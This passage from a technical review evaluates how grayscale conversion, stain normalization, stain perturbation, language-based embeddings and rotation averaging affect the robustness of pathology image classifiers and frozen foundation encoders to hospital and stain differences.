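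Even less evidence supports their untested suggestion that robustness comes from training. They call Phikon and Phikon-v2 a controlled comparison of two pretraining methods, but Phikon-v2 also has more than three times the parameters and over ten times the training patches. The two scored 47.7 and 47.2 percent across slides. Virchow2 had twice as many training slides as Virchow and scored 3.6 points lower. HistoEncoder generalized best but also recorded slide identity most strongly, the opposite of what one would expect if recording slide identity were the main cause of errors. More diverse data and stain augmentation may well help, but this benchmark provides no evidence that they do.

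### Networks trained on gray images

In *A systematic evaluation of grayscale conversion methods for mitigating color variation*, Srisermphoak, Amornphimoltham and colleagues (2026) got much better results from grayscale, mainly because they tested a different intervention, training whole networks on gray images. They compared these with networks trained on color images. Like the grayscale network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained on colored digits, the gray networks could never learn to rely on hue.

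They tried six conversions. Intensity averages the three color values, and Luster takes the midpoint between the largest and the smallest. Two others are the standard formula as implemented in two software libraries. Luminosity gives green slightly more weight than that formula does. The last, ACSRM, is the group's own method and uses the relationships between the colors in each image to calculate how to combine them.

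On images like those in training, color made little difference. At separating cancer from benign tissue in prostate slides from the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, the best color networks reached an F1 score of 0.69 and the best gray network reached 0.71. F1 combines precision, the share of patches called cancer that are cancer, with recall, the share of cancer patches found, and is high only if both are high. At outlining the surface layer of mouth tissue, the best color and gray networks both scored 0.82 for overlap with experts' outlines, on a scale from 0 to 1. On lymph-node slides from two hospitals that both supplied training images, the best scores were 0.70 for color and 0.72 for gray.

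The large differences appeared when they tested the networks trained on Karolinska slides on slides from Radboud:

| Network | F1, color | F1, gray | AUROC, color | AUROC, gray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.32 | 0.57–0.63 | 0.65 | 0.58–0.70 |
| VGG19 | 0.11 | 0.52–0.76 | 0.38 | 0.72–0.84 |
| Swin-B | 0.50 | 0.75–0.78 | 0.61 | 0.83–0.88 |

All 18 combinations of a network with a gray conversion had a higher F1 than the best color network. The improvement is convincing for VGG19 and Swin-B because their AUROC also rose greatly. The color VGG19 had an AUROC below 0.5, meaning it tended to give benign patches higher cancer scores than cancerous ones, so something about the color at Radboud seems to have pushed its scores in the wrong direction.

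For ResNet50, the F1 scores overstate the benefit of grayscale conversion. The published counts imply that about 47 percent of the Radboud patches show cancer, so a model that always predicted cancer would have an F1 of about 0.64. None of the gray ResNet50 networks reached that, and four of the six had a lower AUROC than the color version. The conversion mostly changed how readily the network classified a patch as cancer, and adjusting the color network's threshold might have improved its F1 as much.

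Srisermphoak and colleagues also trained networks to grade how abnormal the nuclei look in breast cancer images from one scanner, then tested them on images of the same tissue from another. For the most abnormal grade, the chosen color network fell from an F1 of 0.44 to 0.14, while Swin-B with ACSRM rose from 0.32 to 0.45. The test set contains only 22 patches of that grade, of which the color network got 3 right and the gray network 14.

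The two versions of the standard formula should produce nearly identical images, so the differences between their scores give some idea of how much such numbers vary by accident. On the second scanner, VGG19 scored 0.35 for this grade with one version and 0.14 with the other. Srisermphoak and colleagues attribute such differences to details of the software, but variation between training runs could also explain them. Either way, the jump from 0.14 to 0.45 is weak evidence. At Radboud the two versions never differed by more than 0.03, and the gains there for VGG19 and Swin-B are much larger.

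How much grayscale helps also depends on what it is compared with. Srisermphoak and colleagues trained the color networks with only flips as augmentation, so that artificial color changes would not hide the networks' sensitivity to natural color differences. A laboratory that already varies stain colors during training might gain much less from grayscale. Srisermphoak and colleagues did not compare grayscale with stain normalization, although they note that grayscale came second among the normalization methods in earlier results by Tellez and colleagues when training used only flips and rotations. In the breast cancer experiment of Dalton and colleagues, which also tested on new institutions, gray and color networks did about equally well.

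A 2026 review, *Benefits of high-magnification and color information in computational pathology*, found only one systematic comparison of full and reduced color, in an earlier paper on ACSRM, and inferred from it that simple conversions may not be enough. The Radboud results suggest otherwise, since with Swin-B the standard formula gave an AUROC of 0.88 and ACSRM gave 0.83.

Srisermphoak and colleagues therefore provide good evidence for removing color before training, at least when nothing else in training reduces the network's reliance on color. This does not contradict the weak result with the frozen pathology encoders, because they had already trained on color images and only the head could adapt to gray ones.

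### Changing the stain to diagnose a model

A transformation that fails to remove a shortcut can still help identify what a model responds to. If changing one property of an image changes the prediction, the model depends on that property or on something else the change disturbed. Grayscale conversion is imprecise for this purpose because it removes all differences in hue at once. Schoenpflug and colleagues instead alter the staining by measured amounts.

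Their protocol relies on a scale in which quantities of dye add up. For each color channel, the optical density is OD = −log(I / I₀), where I is the recorded intensity and I₀ the intensity with no tissue in the way. The optical density of a pixel is then approximately

OD ≈ i_H s_H + i_E s_E + i_R s_R.

Here s_H and s_E are the colors of hematoxylin and eosin on this scale, i_H and i_E are the amounts of each at that pixel, and the last term is the color left over after accounting for both stains. First, one selects target stain colors and strengths from real slides, here from PLISM. Second, one estimates the stain colors and strengths of each test slide from ten small samples. Third, the software separates every patch into its two stains and recombines them using the target values. For example, if a slide's hematoxylin strength is 1.36 and the target is 0.68, the software halves the hematoxylin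 at every pixel without moving the cell outlines.

Schoenpflug and colleagues applied this to 306 models that detect microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of some bowel cancers that affects treatment. They trained 300 of them on frozen embeddings from three encoders, UNI2-h, H-Optimus-1 and Virchow2, and took the other six from earlier publications. They tested the models on slides from 738 patients, in their original form and in four simulated versions: weak stain, strong stain, two stains of similar color and two of clearly different color. The simulated values were realistic, since the original slides covered nearly the whole simulated range and sometimes exceeded it. This is point (a), because only the test images were changed.

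The median change in AUROC was small, between −0.6 and +0.1 points depending on the condition. But some models were far more sensitive, and one lost 7.8 points when the two stains had similar colors. Schoenpflug and colleagues found that each model's highest and lowest AUROC across the five versions differed by 0.7 to 7.9 points. More accurate models were only slightly steadier (correlation −0.28), so a laboratory can't infer stability from accuracy.

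Stability depended on the encoder. Models built on Virchow2 were less stable than those built on UNI2-h or H-Optimus-1, even though Virchow2 scored highest on the robustness index of de Jong and colleagues. That index is based on nearest neighbors, so it need not match how a trained head reacts to a change of stain. One public model used CTransPath, an older and more stain-sensitive encoder, but was still among the ten models that were both accurate and stable. Its head was trained on over 13,000 patients in 16 groups. Schoenpflug and colleagues take this as a sign that a well-trained head can partly make up for an encoder's sensitivity.

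Changing the stain sometimes improved results without retraining. The strong stain gave the best AUROC for 127 of the 306 models and raised the CTransPath model's AUROC from 0.911 to 0.920. Such gains are small, and picking the best of five versions after seeing the test results overstates them. They also don't show that a shortcut was removed, because a heavier stain may simply make the nuclei easier to see.

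A model may do worse on weakly stained slides because faint nuclei are hard to recognize, even if it never used the stain to predict the diagnosis. Evidence of a shortcut would have to show that the errors go in a particular direction. Suppose most of the unstable cancers in the training data came from a hospital that stains heavily. A model that had learned this shortcut should give all slides, including those of stable cancers, higher scores for instability when the software makes their stain heavier. AUROC could miss this because it depends only on the order of the scores, which stays the same if they all rise together. Schoenpflug and colleagues name shifts in the scores as a limitation of measuring robustness by AUROC, so here too it is better to check the scores themselves.

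## Stain normalization in front of a frozen encoder

Stain normalization recolors slides to match the stains of a reference. Like the protocol of Schoenpflug and colleagues, it changes the stain without moving the cell outlines, but its purpose is to make slides from different hospitals look alike. One advantage over grayscale conversion is that the result still looks like an ordinary H&E slide, so it should resemble the images used to pretrain the encoder. Most laboratories use either the Reinhard (2001) or the Macenko (2009) method.

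### How the two methods recolor a slide

Reinhard normalization comes from computer graphics, where its inventors used it to give one picture the look of another, such as the colors of a sunset. It converts the image to a color space with one channel for lightness and two for hue, called Lab. It then shifts and stretches each channel until its mean and standard deviation equal those of the reference. *What Carries the Signal in Pathology Foundation-Model Atlases?* (2026), for example, uses a single slide as the reference for breast cancer images. For each pixel and channel,

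new value = (old value − m) × (s_ref / s) + m_ref,

where m and s are the channel's mean and standard deviation in the image, and m_ref and s_ref are those of the reference. If an image has a mean lightness of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and the reference has 70 and 15, a pixel with a lightness of 50 becomes (50 − 60) × 1.5 + 70 = 55.

This formula does not distinguish stain from tissue. A patch packed with nuclei is darker than a patch of fat, but if the software computes m and s separately for each patch, it gives both the same average lightness. This removes part of a real difference between the tissues along with differences in stain. Computing m and s over the whole slide reduces this problem.

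Macenko normalization uses the physics of the dyes. It has five steps:

1. Convert each color channel to optical density, as Schoenpflug and colleagues do (here with base-10 logarithms).
2. Discard nearly transparent pixels and plot the rest by their red, green and blue densities. Mixtures of two dyes lie close to a plane, which a standard matrix calculation (singular value decomposition) finds.
3. Within the plane, pixels that are almost pure hematoxylin lie at one edge of the cloud of points and those that are almost pure eosin at the other. The directions of the two edges are the slide's stain vectors.
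4. Solve for the amounts of the two stains at each pixel.
5. Scale these amounts so that the heaviest staining matches the reference, multiply them by the reference's stain vectors, and convert the result back to ordinary color.

Suppose a slide's hematoxylin has densities of (0.65, 0.70, 0.29) in red, green and blue, and its eosin has (0.07, 0.99, 0.11). A pixel with densities of (0.411, 0.717, 0.207) then contains 0.6 units of hematoxylin and 0.3 of eosin. If the reference is stained equally strongly, but its hematoxylin has densities of (0.55, 0.76, 0.35) and its eosin has (0.10, 0.95, 0.29), the same amounts give the pixel new densities of (0.360, 0.741, 0.297). On a 0 to 255 scale, the pixel changes from a bluish purple (99, 49, 158) to a redder purple (111, 46, 129).

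In both methods, a pixel's new color depends only on its old color and a few numbers computed from the image or slide. Reinhard normalization equalizes six such numbers, three means and three standard deviations. Neither method sharpens a blurred scan, adds resolution or removes the small blocks left by image compression. A thick section absorbs more light than a thin one, and normalization can correct the resulting darkness but not the greater overlap between nuclei. Blur, resolution, compression and section thickness can all differ between hospitals, so an encoder may still receive a center signature from slides whose colors match perfectly.

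### Identifying the hospital after normalization

Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, tested both methods with nine frozen encoders, the largest with a hundred times as many weights as the smallest. They used lung cancer slides from five institutions in The Cancer Genome Atlas and lymph-node slides from the two hospitals in Camelyon16, Radboud and Utrecht. Both methods used the average color statistics of 500 lung patches as the reference. The researchers embedded about 50,000 patches per institution, with and without normalization, and trained classifiers to predict the institution from the embeddings. No patient's patches appeared in both the training and the test set.

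Without normalization, a linear probe identified a slide's institution almost perfectly on Camelyon16. On the lung slides, it was right more than 90 percent of the time with most encoders, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Both normalization methods lowered this accuracy for every encoder and classifier. But with most encoders, the probe still identified the institution over 80 percent of the time on the lung slides and over 97 percent on Camelyon16.

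By the data-processing inequality, the normalized patches must still have contained most of what distinguishes the two hospitals. The normalization failed to remove it, which could happen even with an encoder that had learned no shortcuts in pretraining.

Some of the remaining signature may come from biological differences between patients. Kömen and colleagues chose slides of one cancer type from one organ to limit these differences, but 11 of the 38 lung slides from one institution were from stage IIIB cancers, while three of the other four institutions had none. They acknowledge that unknown biological differences may account for part of the signature.

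Normalization had a larger effect on classifiers that rely on distances between embeddings, such as a vote among nearest neighbors, than on linear probes. Kömen and colleagues infer that it removes the more dominant parts of the signature and leaves subtler parts that a linear probe can still detect. *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2025) reports that Macenko normalization made embeddings less specific to the slide and, to a smaller extent, to the disease, so it seems to remove some useful information along with the stain differences.

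### Tying the hospital to the diagnosis

To find out whether a head would use the hospital as a shortcut, Kömen and colleagues trained linear heads to separate cancerous from normal Camelyon16 patches, using four training sets in which hospital and diagnosis were tied together more and more closely. They labeled each set by the share of cancerous patches at Radboud and at Utrecht:

| Training set | Radboud, normal | Radboud, cancer | Utrecht, normal | Utrecht, cancer |
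|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/0.5 | 7,500 | 7,500 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| 0.67/0.33 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.83/0.17 | 2,500 | 12,500 | 12,500 | 2,500 |
| 1/0 | 0 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 0 |

Every training set has 15,000 patches from each hospital and 15,000 of each class, so only the pairing of hospital and class changes. The test set is fixed and reverses the pairing, with 5,000 normal patches from Radboud and 5,000 cancerous ones from Utrecht. A head trained on the set where hospital and class are fully tied would get every test patch wrong if it learned only to recognize the hospital.

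Accuracy was above 90 percent with the balanced training set but already considerably lower with the 0.83/0.17 set. With the fully tied set, it was below the 50 percent expected from guessing, and as low as about 20 percent for some encoders. Reinhard and Macenko normalization both raised accuracy with the unbalanced sets, especially the two most extreme ones, but it stayed far below that of the balanced set, and with the fully tied set it remained below chance.

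All four cases used the same frozen encoder and test patches. Heads trained on balanced data exceeded 90 percent, so the embeddings contained enough information about the tumor for a linear head to detect it. The failures came from the head's training data, in which the hospital was a good predictor of the diagnosis. An encoder whose embeddings carried no information about the hospital would have prevented these failures, but balancing the training data also prevented them without changing the encoder.

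An odds calculation shows why accuracy falls gradually. Suppose the tissue in a patch from Utrecht favors cancer by 4 to 1. In the 0.83/0.17 set, Utrecht patches are normal five times as often as they are cancerous. If tissue and hospital are independent within each class, a head that combines the two correctly for its training data multiplies the odds, gets 4 to 5, and calls the patch normal. In the 0.67/0.33 set, the hospital favors normal by only 2 to 1, so the combined odds of 4 to 2 still favor cancer. In the fully tied set, every Utrecht patch is normal, so nothing in the training data shows that the tissue should outweigh the hospital.

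The same calculation suggests that making the hospital slightly harder to recognize should help very little. If normalization lowers recognition accuracy from 100 to 97 percent, the hospital in the 0.83/0.17 set is still evidence for normal by 4.4 to 1, and the head still gets the patch wrong. The improvement that Kömen and colleagues observed may have come from how heads learn. They cite earlier work showing that networks tend to rely on features that are easy to access, even when other features are more predictive. If normalization removes the dominant parts of the signature, a head trained for a limited time may rely more on the tissue, even though a probe trained to identify the hospital still succeeds.

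The hospital is easy to identify from the original embeddings. Kömen and colleagues reduced the embeddings of the lung slides to their principal components, the directions along which they vary most. For UNI, whose embeddings have 1,024 numbers, 10 components were enough for a nearest-neighbor classifier to identify the institution almost as well as with the full embedding. In another test, on Camelyon16, they measured distances from one cancerous patch and found that cancerous patches from the other hospital were about as far away as normal patches from the same hospital.

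More recent encoders, such as UNI and Virchow, generally encoded the institution more strongly than older ones, but heads built on them were somewhat more accurate on the partly tied sets. A better representation of the tumor can compensate for a stronger institutional signature. As with the chest X-rays, how strongly an encoder records a nuisance feature is a poor guide to how much harm that feature does.

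The experiment is small, with 30,000 training patches from twelve slides and 10,000 test patches from only four. The five repetitions reused the same slides, so their spread doesn't reflect how much the results depend on which slides were chosen. The complete reversal of hospital and diagnosis is also harsher than most real changes between hospitals. But the shortcut stayed hidden in a realistic way. Kömen and colleagues chose the final version of each head by its performance on validation slides with the same pairing of hospital and diagnosis as the training set, which favors heads that use the shortcut. A laboratory with confounded data would do the same without knowing it.

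### The same test with newer encoders

*Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with encoders including Virchow2, UNI2-h and H-optimus-1. It used 56 Camelyon16 slides with 200 patches from each, with 6,400 patches for training and 1,600 for testing. Using more slides with fewer patches each makes the result less dependent on any one slide. In the fully tied training set, all the normal patches came from Radboud and all the cancerous ones from Utrecht, and the test set reversed this.

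Without normalization, the encoders did well with the balanced set, but their AUROC fell almost to 0 with the fully tied set. This means the heads gave nearly every normal patch a higher cancer score than nearly every cancerous patch, as one would expect if they used the hospital in place of the diagnosis. Larger pretraining sets and newer methods had not made these encoders safe to use with confounded data.

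Macenko normalization improved the results but did not fully solve the problem. Reinhard normalization helped less, and several encoders stayed near 0. Zhang and colleagues note that this is consistent with PathoROB's tests of such corrections. The difference between the methods is plausible because Reinhard normalization matches the averages of whole color channels, so the two stains can still differ in color afterward, whereas Macenko normalization adjusts each stain separately.

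They also ran the test on lung slides from three institutions, tying one class to one institution and the other class to the remaining two. No image encoder reached an AUC of 0.5 with the fully tied set, even with Macenko normalization.

### Describing the tissue in words

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the image with a written description before computing an embedding. Their method, GLMP, first uses Virchow2 to sort a slide's patches into 10 groups and selects 25 typical patches from each. It then sends all 250 patches to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model that accepts images, with instructions to describe features of each group such as tissue arrangement, cell appearance, inflammation and dead tissue, and to leave out technical artifacts. A text encoder turns each description into an embedding, averaged over ten runs. Finally, each patch receives a weighted average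 of the ten groups' embeddings, with the most weight on the groups most similar to it.

Describing the image in text transforms it far more drastically than recoloring does, but it is still an inference-time change because the weights of the pretrained models stay the same. Like the normalization tests, it is an example of point (b), since the head trains on the new embeddings. A short text about cells and tissue can carry little information about the color of the stain or the sharpness of the scanner.

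On Camelyon16, heads trained on these embeddings remained almost perfect with every training set, including the fully tied one. A linear probe on the embeddings identified the hospital 62 percent of the time, compared with more than 99 percent for the image encoders and 50 percent for guessing. When Zhang and colleagues changed the instructions to also ask for stain color and scanner artifacts, the figure rose to 73 percent. This supports their explanation that the original instructions filter out part of the hospital's signature, though the probe still did far worse than it did on the image encoders.

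The results on the lung slides were weaker. GLMP's AUC also fell as institution and diagnosis became more closely tied, though it was the only method to stay above 0.5 on the set where they were fully tied. The probe identified the institution 47.5 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing, so the descriptions still contained some information about the slides' source. Without a comparison of the same tissue processed at different institutions, we can't tell whether that information came from slide processing or from differences between patients.

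The Camelyon16 comparison may also favor GLMP for a reason unrelated to the hospital. In the tied experiment, all the cancerous patches came from slides with metastases and all the normal ones from slides without. GLMP's language model received 250 patches from a slide at once, and each patch's embedding mixed in descriptions of other groups from the same slide. The image encoders processed one patch at a time, so they had no information about the rest of the slide, which in this experiment always belonged to the same class as the patch. Giving them the same context would show how much it helped GLMP.

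Replacing the image can also reduce performance. When Zhang and colleagues mixed slides from both Camelyon16 hospitals in training and testing, GLMP's AUC was 0.965, while the pathology encoders reached 0.986 to 0.994. When they tested on a hospital absent from training, GLMP's AUC was 0.971, still below all the pathology encoders. On the lung slides, GLMP did slightly better than the best image encoder at a hospital absent from training, with an AUC of 0.891 compared with 0.881. Its accuracy also depends heavily on the language model. In a separate test on Camelyon16, replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash reduced accuracy from 91 to 74 percent. Zhang and colleagues judged the descriptions by how well the final embeddings worked and did not check whether the descriptions were clinically correct.

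### When recoloring improves ordinary accuracy

Most laboratories use normalization to improve accuracy at new hospitals, and don't deliberately correlate hospital with diagnosis. The largest gains come from networks trained directly on the slides. *SemaNorm* (Chattoraj, Pratiher and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to undo strong artificial stain changes. Two penalties discourage the network from altering the tissue. One compares the frozen encoder Phikon's embeddings of the restored and original patches, and the other compares maps of their cell nuclei.

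They then trained a classifier from scratch on lymph-node patches from three hospitals and tested it on patches from another one:

| Normalization | Accuracy at the new hospital |
|---|---|
| None | 78.1% |
| Reinhard | 83.2% |
| Macenko | 85.7% |
| SemaNorm | 91.6% |

These improvements are substantial, but Chattoraj and colleagues chose a stain-sensitive classifier so that a more robust encoder would not hide the differences between the methods. The table therefore doesn't show how normalization would affect a head on a frozen pathology encoder.

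They measured how far each method moved the embeddings of the frozen encoder UNI. The cosine similarity between the embeddings of original and normalized patches, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, was 0.931 for Reinhard, 0.952 for Macenko and 0.988 for SemaNorm. They interpret the lower values as a sign that the older methods change the content of the image as well as its color. But a method that left every patch untouched would score 1, so a high value could also mean that the method removed less of the stain difference from UNI's embeddings. Measuring how well a probe could still identify the hospital would help to separate these explanations.

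A network that has learned to tolerate color differences may not benefit from normalization. In *Are nuclear masks all you need for improved out-of-domain generalisation?* (2024), Tomar, Binder and Kleppe trained networks on slides from one of five hospitals and tested them on the other four. Macenko normalization raised average accuracy from 62.4 to 73.3 percent. When they varied color and blur at random during training, accuracy was 85.5 percent without normalization and 82.4 percent with it. Pathology encoders usually train on varied colors too, so they probably benefit less from normalization than the classifier in the SemaNorm experiment.

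The best-known evidence on frozen encoders is *A Good Feature Extractor Is All You Need for Weakly Supervised Learning* (Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues, November 2023), which compared more than 6,000 trained models built on ten encoders, six of them pretrained on pathology slides. The models predicted nine properties of whole slides, such as breast cancer subtype and mutations in bowel cancer, and the test slides came from institutions outside the training set. Macenko normalization of both training and test slides brought no clear benefit with any encoder, even those pretrained only on ordinary photographs. An extended version, *Benchmarking Pathology Feature Extractors for Whole Slide Image Classification*, used more than 10,000 training runs, added UNI, and found the same result. It also found no consistent difference between normalizing slide by slide and patch by patch.

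Wölflein and colleagues provide good evidence against a large, consistent benefit from stain normalization, but they don't rule out a small one. For each encoder, they pooled the changes in AUROC across all nine tasks and reported that the middle 95 percent of these changes included 0. That range reflects differences between tasks and training runs, so it can include 0 even if the average effect is slightly positive or normalization helps with particular tasks. They also limit their claim to predictions about whole slides.

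A benefit can also depend on which hospital supplies the test slides. Breen, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *A comprehensive evaluation of histopathology foundation models for ovarian cancer subtype classification*, applied both methods before a frozen encoder pretrained on photographs. Each method raised balanced accuracy (the average of the per-class accuracies) by more than 5 percentage points on one outside collection, but neither helped on another, more varied collection. None of the differences was statistically significant. Nearly all the pathology encoders did better without normalization than the photograph encoder did with it.

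Zhang and colleagues tested heads for six recent pathology encoders on data from new hospitals, without tying hospital to diagnosis, and found similarly mixed results. On Camelyon16, Macenko normalization raised or lowered the AUC by less than 0.005. On the lung slides, it raised the AUC for four encoders and lowered it for two, with changes from −0.010 to +0.032.

These small effects are compatible with the larger ones in the tied experiments. If the hospital doesn't predict the diagnosis in the training data, a head is unlikely to rely much on the center signature, so weakening that signature helps little. If the two are tied, weakening the signature can prevent many errors. Normalization can therefore reduce shortcut errors even if its average benefit on ordinary tests is near zero, but a large benefit on a tied test doesn't mean that it will improve a well-balanced classifier.

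A recent method, also called normalization, changes the encoder's training instead. In *Histopathology Image Normalization via Latent Manifold Compaction*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate the two stains, scale each by a random factor between 0.5 and 2, and train a small encoder to give all versions of a patch the same embedding. They trained it on prostate biopsies and tested a classifier on surgical tissue prepared by a different workflow. Overall accuracy was 10.8 percent without normalization, 25.4 percent with Macenko normalization and 45.7 percent with the new encoder. The accuracies for the individual classes imply that about 30 percent of the test patches were benign, so always answering "benign" would have scored higher than Macenko normalization. In a second test, finding dividing cells in images from scanners absent from training, the average F1 rose from 0.369 without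 normalization to 0.482 with Macenko normalization and 0.626 with the new encoder. Both comparisons suggest that training an encoder to ignore stain strength can work better than recoloring its input, at least when the encoder is small and all its training images come from one source.

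## Averaging predictions over transformed copies of an image

Test-time averaging makes several transformed copies of each image, runs them all through the model and averages the outputs, whereas stain normalization converts each image to one standard version. In pathology the copies are usually rotations and reflections, because a patch of tissue has no natural top or bottom and rotating or reflecting it doesn't change the diagnosis.

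Let G be a set of |G| transformations, g·x the image x after transformation g, and f(x) the model's output, such as its score for cancer. The averaged output is

f̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ f(g·x),

where the sum runs over every g in G. For a square patch, G can contain the rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, each with and without a mirror reflection, which makes eight copies.

### Why orientation stops mattering

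If someone turns the patch by 90 degrees before using the model, the same eight copies come out in a different order. The model gives them the same eight scores, so the average is the same. In symbols, for any h in G,

f̄(h·x) = (1/|G|) Σ f(g·h·x),

and as g runs through the eight transformations, the combination of h followed by g also runs through all eight, once each. The result is exact for any f, even a network that is very sensitive to orientation.

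The argument needs G to be a group, so combining two of its members must give another member, and each member must have one that undoes it. The original and the 90-degree turn alone do not form a group. If the patch arrives already turned by 90 degrees, the two copies are at 90 and 180 degrees, and the average can change. Quarter turns also move pixels without changing their values. In *Are the Latent Representations of Foundation Models for Pathology Invariant to Rotation?*, Elphick, Turajlic and Yang (2024) rotated kidney cancer patches in steps of 15 degrees and compared the embeddings from twelve pathology encoders with those of the unrotated patches. Agreement was lowest halfway between quarter turns, such as at 45 degrees, probably because those rotations change what appears in the corners.

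Invariance doesn't make a model accurate, since a model that always answers "benign" is invariant too. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, prove that averaging reduces the error under certain conditions. The right answer must not depend on the transformation, and the data must share the symmetry, so that a patch is equally likely to turn up in any of its orientations. Any noise in the labels must average zero and be independent of the image. Then, with Y the label and X the image,

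E[(Y − f(X))²] − E[(Y − f̄(X))²] = E[(f(X) − f̄(X))²].

The right side is the variance of the scores across the copies of a patch, averaged over patches. It is positive unless the model was already invariant. For example, suppose the correct score is 1 and the model gives 0.9 in four orientations and 0.5 in the other four. The average squared error of a single orientation is (0.01 + 0.25)/2 = 0.13. The averaged score is 0.7, which has a squared error of 0.09. The improvement of 0.04 equals the variance of the eight scores. Averaging cannot remove the remaining 0.09, which comes from error the copies share.

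The theorem is about squared error, and averaging can reduce squared error while lowering accuracy. Suppose a cancerous patch gets a score of +0.5 in six orientations and −4 in two, where a positive score means cancer. A single random orientation gives the right answer 75 percent of the time, but the average score is −0.625, which misclassifies the patch as non-cancerous. If the correct score is 1, averaging still reduces the squared error, from a mean of 6.44 for a single random orientation to 2.64.

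### Averaging compared with training on transformed copies

One can also add rotated copies to the training data, which encourages a network to become invariant. In *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020) concluded that averaging is better than training augmentation, which is better than doing neither. Their argument also assumes that the data share the symmetry. It applies to convex losses, such as squared error, for which the loss of an average is never more than the average of the losses. Averaging a network's outputs over the copies therefore gives an expected loss no higher than using its output on a single copy.

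This inequality compares a network with its own averaged version. It is a reason to average the outputs of a network trained with augmentation, but it doesn't show that averaging can replace augmentation, because training with augmentation produces a different network. Lyle and colleagues also rank the methods by theoretical upper limits on their error. A method's actual error can be far below its limit, so this ranking may not match the order of the actual errors.

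Their experiments show that invariance learned from one kind of image may not carry over to another. They trained networks on handwritten digits in all four quarter-turn orientations and measured how much the output changed when they rotated a test image. As training went on, the output changed less for new digits but more for pictures of clothing. Averaging over the four orientations would have made the output exactly invariant for both. A pathology encoder could have the same problem on tissue unlike its training data, and averaging would fully correct it for orientation.

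### Fifteen frozen encoders

Chen, Foit and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?*, measured how much this remedy helps. They froze nine pathology encoders and six general ones pretrained on ordinary photographs, and trained linear heads on a single copy of each training patch. At test time they averaged each head's outputs over the eight rotations and reflections of the patch. This is point (c) in the list of places to intervene, and it leaves the encoder and head unchanged.

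The four datasets were TCGA-UT, with 31 tissue classes from many organs, two versions of a colorectal dataset with nine tissue types, and MHIST, with two kinds of colorectal polyp. The table gives balanced accuracy before averaging and the gain from averaging in percentage points:

| Dataset | Pathology encoders | Gain | General encoders | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCGA-UT | 73.8% | 0.50 | 46.4% | 1.98 |
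| Colorectal, normalized | 94.0% | 0.29 | 89.1% | 0.93 |
| Colorectal, unnormalized | 86.9% | 0.30 | 74.3% | 0.64 |
| MHIST | 77.3% | 0.11 | 76.1% | 1.56 |

The mean gain from averaging was 0.30 points for the pathology encoders and 1.28 for the general ones. Averaging improved results for 50 of the 60 combinations of encoder and dataset, and corrected about 1.6 predictions for every one it made wrong. For the pathology encoders, the gain is clearly positive over all four datasets together, but TCGA-UT is the only individual dataset on which the 95 percent interval excludes zero. A network built to be exactly invariant gained 0.00 points, as expected.

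These gains are reliable but require eight times the computation. Chen and colleagues reduced the computation by averaging only when the head was unsure about the original image. On TCGA-UT, averaging for 21 percent of the patches kept about 85 percent of the pathology encoders' gain. The head's uncertainty was a good indicator of which predictions averaging would change, but it barely indicated whether a change would correct a mistake or introduce one.

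Fine-tuning the general encoders on each dataset, with random rotations, reflections and color changes, helped much more than averaging. It raised their mean accuracy from 71.5 to 79.9 percent. Averaging then added 0.80 points, compared with 1.28 when the encoders were frozen. Fine-tuning seems to have already provided part of the benefit of averaging, except on MHIST, where 2,175 training patches were probably too few for the encoders to learn invariance. Fine-tuning also taught the encoders about tissue, so most of the 8.4-point increase may have little to do with orientation.

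Averaging had no measurable effect on the diagnosis of whole slides. Chen and colleagues trained slide-level models on lymph-node slides from four hospitals and tested them on a fifth. Across six encoders, averaging changed the AUROC by no more than 0.003 in either direction, with 95 percent confidence. On the PANDA prostate biopsies, a measure of agreement with the reference labels was 0.905 without averaging and 0.901 with it. A slide-level model already pools hundreds or thousands of patches, so small changes in individual patches mostly cancel out. The lymph-node result also fits the fact that rotating a slide does not correct for a new hospital's unfamiliar stain or scanner.

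### When a prediction flips

The smaller gains of the pathology encoders are probably not explained by their embeddings changing less when the patch is rotated. Chen and colleagues measured the cosine similarity among the eight embeddings of a patch, and the mean was nearly the same for the pathology encoders (0.953) as for the general ones (0.942). A larger difference was plausible because Elphick and colleagues had found that pathology encoders trained with rotated patches have more stable embeddings than those trained without them.

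The difference came from how far the embeddings were from the head's decision boundary, where its two leading classes get equal scores. For each patch, Chen and colleagues measured the distance m from the original embedding to the boundary and the standard deviation s of the eight copies' embeddings in the direction that crosses it. If m is 2 and s is 0.5, all the copies are probably on the same side, and averaging does not change the prediction. If m is 0.3 and s is still 0.5, some copies are probably on the other side, and the average may be too. On TCGA-UT, m was smaller than s for 9.9 percent of patches with pathology encoders and 33.9 percent with general ones.

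The ratio m/s had an AUROC of 0.954 for predicting which diagnoses would flip. The overall similarity of the eight embeddings had an AUROC of 0.568, barely better than chance. The AUROC for m/s is high partly by construction, because with a linear head a diagnosis can flip only if the average crosses a boundary. The low AUROC for similarity is more informative, because it shows that an encoder can record orientation quite strongly without affecting the diagnosis if the classes are far enough apart. Kim and colleagues found the same for the patient's sex in chest X-rays.

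### What the drop without normalized patches measures

Chen and colleagues also compared the two colorectal datasets, which come from the same slides with and without Macenko normalization. The pathology encoders' accuracy was 7.2 points lower on the unnormalized version. Averaging added about 0.3 points on both versions, so the gap barely changed. Chen and colleagues conclude that stain normalization matters far more than averaging over orientations, and recommend prioritizing it.

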